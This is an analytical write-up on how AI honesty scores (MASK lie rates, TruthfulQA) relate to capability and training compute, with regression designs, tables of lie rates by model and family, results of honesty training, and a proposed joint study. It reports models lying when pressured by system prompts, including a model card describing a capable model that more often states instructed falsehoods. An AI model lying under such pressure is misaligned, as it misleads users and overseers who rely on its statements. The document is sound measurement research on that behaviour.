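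$$H = a + b\,C + c\,S + d\,C S + e$$

Here $H$ is a model's honesty score, $C$ is its capability score, and $S$ is the base-10 logarithm of its training compute, measured from the sample average. The slope of honesty on capability is then $b + dS$. With invented values of $b = -4$ and $d = 2$, a model one unit more capable scores 4 points lower on honesty at average compute and 6 points lower at a tenth of that. The slope is zero at a hundred times the average, and above that more capable models score higher on honesty.

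A positive $d$ means the slope rises with scale, a negative $d$ means it falls, and a $d$ of zero means the relation is the same at every size. Whether capable models are honest depends on the whole slope, not just the sign of $d$. The regression also compares slopes, and range restriction in capability changes correlations but not slopes.

Capability and scale usually rise together, which makes $d$ hard to estimate. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena ratings correlated 0.62 with capability and 0.62 with compute, so neither explains the ratings better. If capability and scale were perfectly correlated, the product $CS$ would be $C^2$. A curved relation between honesty and capability, such as lying that levels off once models know most of the facts, would then look like an interaction.

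Adding $C^2$ and $S^2$ to the regression removes this confusion but costs precision. If capability and log compute are normally distributed and correlate at $r$, the standard error of $d$ grows by a factor of

$$\frac{\sqrt{1+r^2}}{1-r^2}$$

The multiplier is 2.3 with Kearns's figure of 47% shared variance between size and the largest factor, and 14 if their correlation is 0.95.

### TruthfulQA's reversal

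The relation between TruthfulQA scores and scale has already reversed once. In 2021, Lin and colleagues found that larger models, including larger versions of GPT-3, gave fewer true answers. This fits the expectation that a model that predicts human text better should repeat popular misconceptions more often.

| Parameters | True answers | True but uninformative | True and informative | True share of informative answers |
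|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 22.8% | 14.2% | 20% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 12.6% | 19.3% | 22% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 4.3% | 19.3% | 20% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 2.2% | 18.2% | 19% |

The whole fall in truthfulness comes from larger versions of GPT-3 giving fewer true answers that told the user nothing. They gave informative answers more often, and at every size about one in five of those was right. This can't be the full explanation, because larger models also did worse on the multiple-choice version of the test, where a vague answer is impossible. On that version, the 6-billion-parameter model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 12% less truthful than the 125-million-parameter one.

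The choice of questions made the trend somewhat steeper. Lin and colleagues selected 437 of the 817 questions by discarding candidates that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly. On the other 380, the largest GPT-3's average truth score was 0.284, slightly above the 6.7-billion-parameter version's 0.258 but well below the smallest version's 0.378.

The trend soon reversed. Lin and colleagues added results for three newer series of models, from Anthropic, DeepMind (Gopher) and OpenAI (InstructGPT), and in each series multiple-choice scores rose with size among the largest models. The rise was slow at first. On a straight-line extrapolation, an InstructGPT model with 10²⁰ parameters would have scored only 48%, against 95% for a person. By 2024, TruthfulQA was one of the safety tests most closely correlated with capability.

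Knowledge alone doesn't explain the reversal, because the large models of 2021 already knew more than the small ones. Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models did better on those versions. Knowledge probably started to raise TruthfulQA scores only once something stopped models from giving the popular answer.

Training after the initial text prediction is the best candidate for explaining the difference. Anthropic had trained its model to behave as if it always had a prompt encouraging helpful, honest and harmless answers. Without this step, its larger models did worse than its smaller ones, as GPT-3's had. Prompts also had a large effect on GPT-3. The 175-billion-parameter version answered truthfully 58.1% of the time with a helpful prompt and 12.5% with a harmful one, although the helpful prompt raised the score mainly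 by making the answers less informative. Gopher's developers had filtered its training text more heavily for quality, so better data may have helped too.

Answer format accounts for some of the later rise, since free-form truthfulness is much less correlated with capability than multiple-choice accuracy. Contamination is unlikely to explain the first reversals, because those models appeared within months of the benchmark. Later models may well have been trained on the published answers. Testing them on new, similar questions would show how much this affects their scores.

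The interaction model can therefore be misleading. Suppose the small models in a sample are untuned and the large ones are tuned. Truthfulness would fall with capability among the small models and rise with it among the large ones. The estimate of $d$ would then be positive because of training, not scale.

### Honesty scores since 2025

MASK's original results showed honesty falling as compute rose. In a forum post about the benchmark, Ren and colleagues were confident that honesty does not improve with scale, but not that it falls, because other versions of the score gave weaker correlations.

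Some newer scores come from Scale AI's *MASK* leaderboard, which uses the 500 private examples. xAI, which develops the Grok models, publishes lie rates in documents including its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). The forum post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes the rate for Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarises Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview and two earlier models. The table converts each lie rate to an honesty score by subtracting it from 100%.

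| Model | Date | Version of the test | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Private examples | 72.3% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | February 2025 | Private examples | 56.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental | March 2025 | Private examples | 55.9% |
| DeepSeek V3 (updated) | March 2025 | Private examples | 44.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | Private examples | 49.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | May 2025 | Private examples | 95.3% |
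| Claude Opus 4, thinking | May 2025 | Private examples | 87.9% |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | xAI's run | 57% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | xAI's run | 28.1% |
| Grok 4.1, thinking | November 2025 | xAI's run | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | early 2026 | Anthropic's run | 90.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | early 2026 | Anthropic's run | 89.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Anthropic's run | 95.4% |
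| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | Modified by xAI | 73% |

The developer now seems to matter more than capability. Among the 2025 models, every Claude model scored above 70% and every other model scored below 60%. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of an independent replication, also suggests this. It reports results for seven new models without naming them. Most fell on or below the original downward trend, but two were far more honest than expected from their compute, and both were also among the most accurate.

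Honesty shows no steady trend within a developer's models either. Grok Code Fast 1 lied much more than Grok 4, although xAI considered it weaker in potentially dangerous skills. Anthropic's smaller Sonnet model was more honest than its larger Opus model in version 4, but slightly less honest in version 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, describes the model as the company's most capable yet but less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. When it judges that a falsehood would do little harm, it more often follows system prompts that instruct it to state one.

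The latest Grok scores use a more lenient definition of lying, which excludes falsehoods told in obvious role-play. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* reports a lie rate of 0.67% and xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports 1.90%, down from 27% for Grok 4.20, but it is unknown how much of the drop comes from the new definition and how much from the change of model. Honesty scores this close to the maximum would also push the estimated slope towards zero among the newest models.

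MASK's pressure prompts may also favour later models over the seven that contributors tested them against while writing them, which included GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two sizes of Llama 3.1. This can't be a dominant effect, since Grok 2 and DeepSeek V3 were not among the seven and lied more often than all the other models in the original study.

### Comparing sizes within one family

Comparing sizes within one family removes most differences in training recipe. The full results from Ren and colleagues include seven sizes of Qwen2.5, all instruction-tuned.

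| Parameters (billions) | Accuracy | Lies | Lies as a share of clear answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20.8% | 15.4% | 49% |
| 1.5 | 28.8% | 26.9% | 51% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 33.8% | 52% |
| 7 | 51.6% | 39.0% | 57% |
| 14 | 64.4% | 47.7% | 64% |
| 32 | 63.7% | 43.9% | 60% |
| 72 | 66.0% | 49.2% | 68% |

Among clear answers (those that were either lies or openly honest), the share that were lies rises by about 9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. Larger Qwen2.5 models therefore seem to be more willing to lie, not just to have more beliefs they could contradict.

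Other families trend in the same direction, but less consistently. In Llama 2, the share rises only from 44% at 7 billion parameters to 49% at 70 billion. In Qwen1.5, it rises from 56% at 7 billion to 66% at 72 billion, then falls back to 56% at 110 billion. The largest Llama 3.1 model also lied less than the 70-billion version. A linear fit to either Qwen1.5 or Llama 3.1 would hide the drop at the largest size.

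These comparisons separate the effect of size from that of recipe, but not from that of capability. Across the seven Qwen2.5 models, accuracy and log size correlate at 0.95, which makes the standard error of $d$ 14 times as large. Data from one family can therefore show whether honesty changes with size, but can hardly show whether capability affects honesty differently in large models.

### Comparing training on one base model

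Models built on the same base model have the same size and share most of their training compute, so differences between them come mainly from later training. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the base version of V3. Ren and colleagues found that R1 lied on 42.9% of examples and V3 on 53.5%, although R1 was more accurate (79.6% against 71.6%). R1 also gave openly honest replies more often.

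QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5 32B, lied on 25.2% of examples, against 43.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. But QwQ was also openly honest less often (20.3% against 28.7%), and most of the drop in lying comes from evasions and missing beliefs. Among clear answers, the share that were lies fell only from 60% to 55%.

Neither developer was specifically trying to train honesty in those cases. Ren and colleagues did test two methods intended to increase it, on Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. One adds a system prompt with a request for honest answers. The other, LoRRA, trains a small set of extra parameters to shift the model's internal activity towards the pattern that an honesty prompt produces.

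| Method | Gain in honesty score, 7 billion | Gain, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty prompt | 12.2 points | 8.8 points |
| LoRRA | 6.6 points | 13.1 points |

All four gains are larger than the difference between the two untreated models, whose lie rates were 21.5% and 24.7%. The prompt worked better on the smaller model and LoRRA worked better on the larger one, so the results don't show whether larger models are easier to make honest. Part of each gain could also come from evasion.

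Developers rarely publish such comparisons. xAI says that honesty training reduced lying in Grok 4.1, but gives no lying rate for the model without it, and the released model lied more than Grok 4. For Grok 4.20, xAI suggests that better instruction-following may have improved honesty. This is slightly odd, because in the same model card xAI says that better obedience to system prompts made the model more vulnerable to prompts that encourage misuse. xAI also penalised deception during training, which seems a more direct cause.

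The amount of reasoning a model does before answering can change its score, even when its size and training stay the same. On Scale AI's leaderboard, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 82.1% with reasoning and 72.3% without it, while o3-mini scored 49.7% at its low reasoning setting and 46.8% at its high one. An analyst should therefore fix the reasoning setting or record it as a separate variable.

### A design for the joint test

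The sample should include several open model families with at least five sizes each, along with models of similar scale but different capability, such as older and newer generations or small models distilled from strong ones. The analyst should give every base model the same instruction tuning, so that the tuning recipe doesn't vary with size, and then make a second copy of each model with honesty training added.

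The capability score should exclude honesty tests. The main honesty measure should be the lie rate on examples where every model has a belief, with evasions recorded separately. A test that gives models an incentive to lie without instructing them to would show whether obedience explains the result. Adding TruthfulQA would show how much the answer changes when the measure depends heavily on knowledge.

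**Controls.** For model $i$ in family $f$, the regression becomes

$$H_{if} = a_f + bC + cS + dCS + tT + uTS + pC^2 + qS^2 + e$$

where $T$ is 1 for the honesty-trained copy and 0 for the other. The family intercept $a_f$ absorbs differences between recipes, and $u$ shows whether honesty training works better on larger models. Release date and instruction-following scores are worth adding if the sample is large enough. All models need the same prompts, judge and reasoning setting, and the analyst should repeat the regression on logit scores in case of ceiling effects.

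The number of models needed depends mostly on how strongly capability correlates with scale. Suppose every variable is standardised, $d$ is 0.3, and the other terms leave 70% of the variance in honesty unexplained. Having an 80% chance of detecting the interaction then requires about 60 independent models if capability and scale are uncorrelated, 320 if they correlate at 0.69, and 12,000 if they correlate at 0.95.

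Running the honesty test is the easier part. The MASK replication included seven full runs and was done as a five-week project, using an existing implementation from the UK AI Security Institute. Anyone reusing that implementation should check that they have a recent version, because an earlier one used a stricter standard for judging beliefs than the original benchmark.

| Hypothesis | Result that would count against it |
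|---|---|
| Honesty's relation to capability changes with scale | The interval for $d$ includes only negligible values once the squared terms and training are in the regression. |
| Larger models lie more only because they know more | Lie rates still rise with size on examples where every model has a belief. |
| Differences in later training explain the trend with size | The trend is just as strong among models that received identical tuning. |
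| Larger models lie more because they follow instructions better | The trend is just as strong when models have an incentive to lie but no instruction. |
| Honesty training works equally well at every size | The interval for $u$ excludes zero, on both raw and logit scores. |
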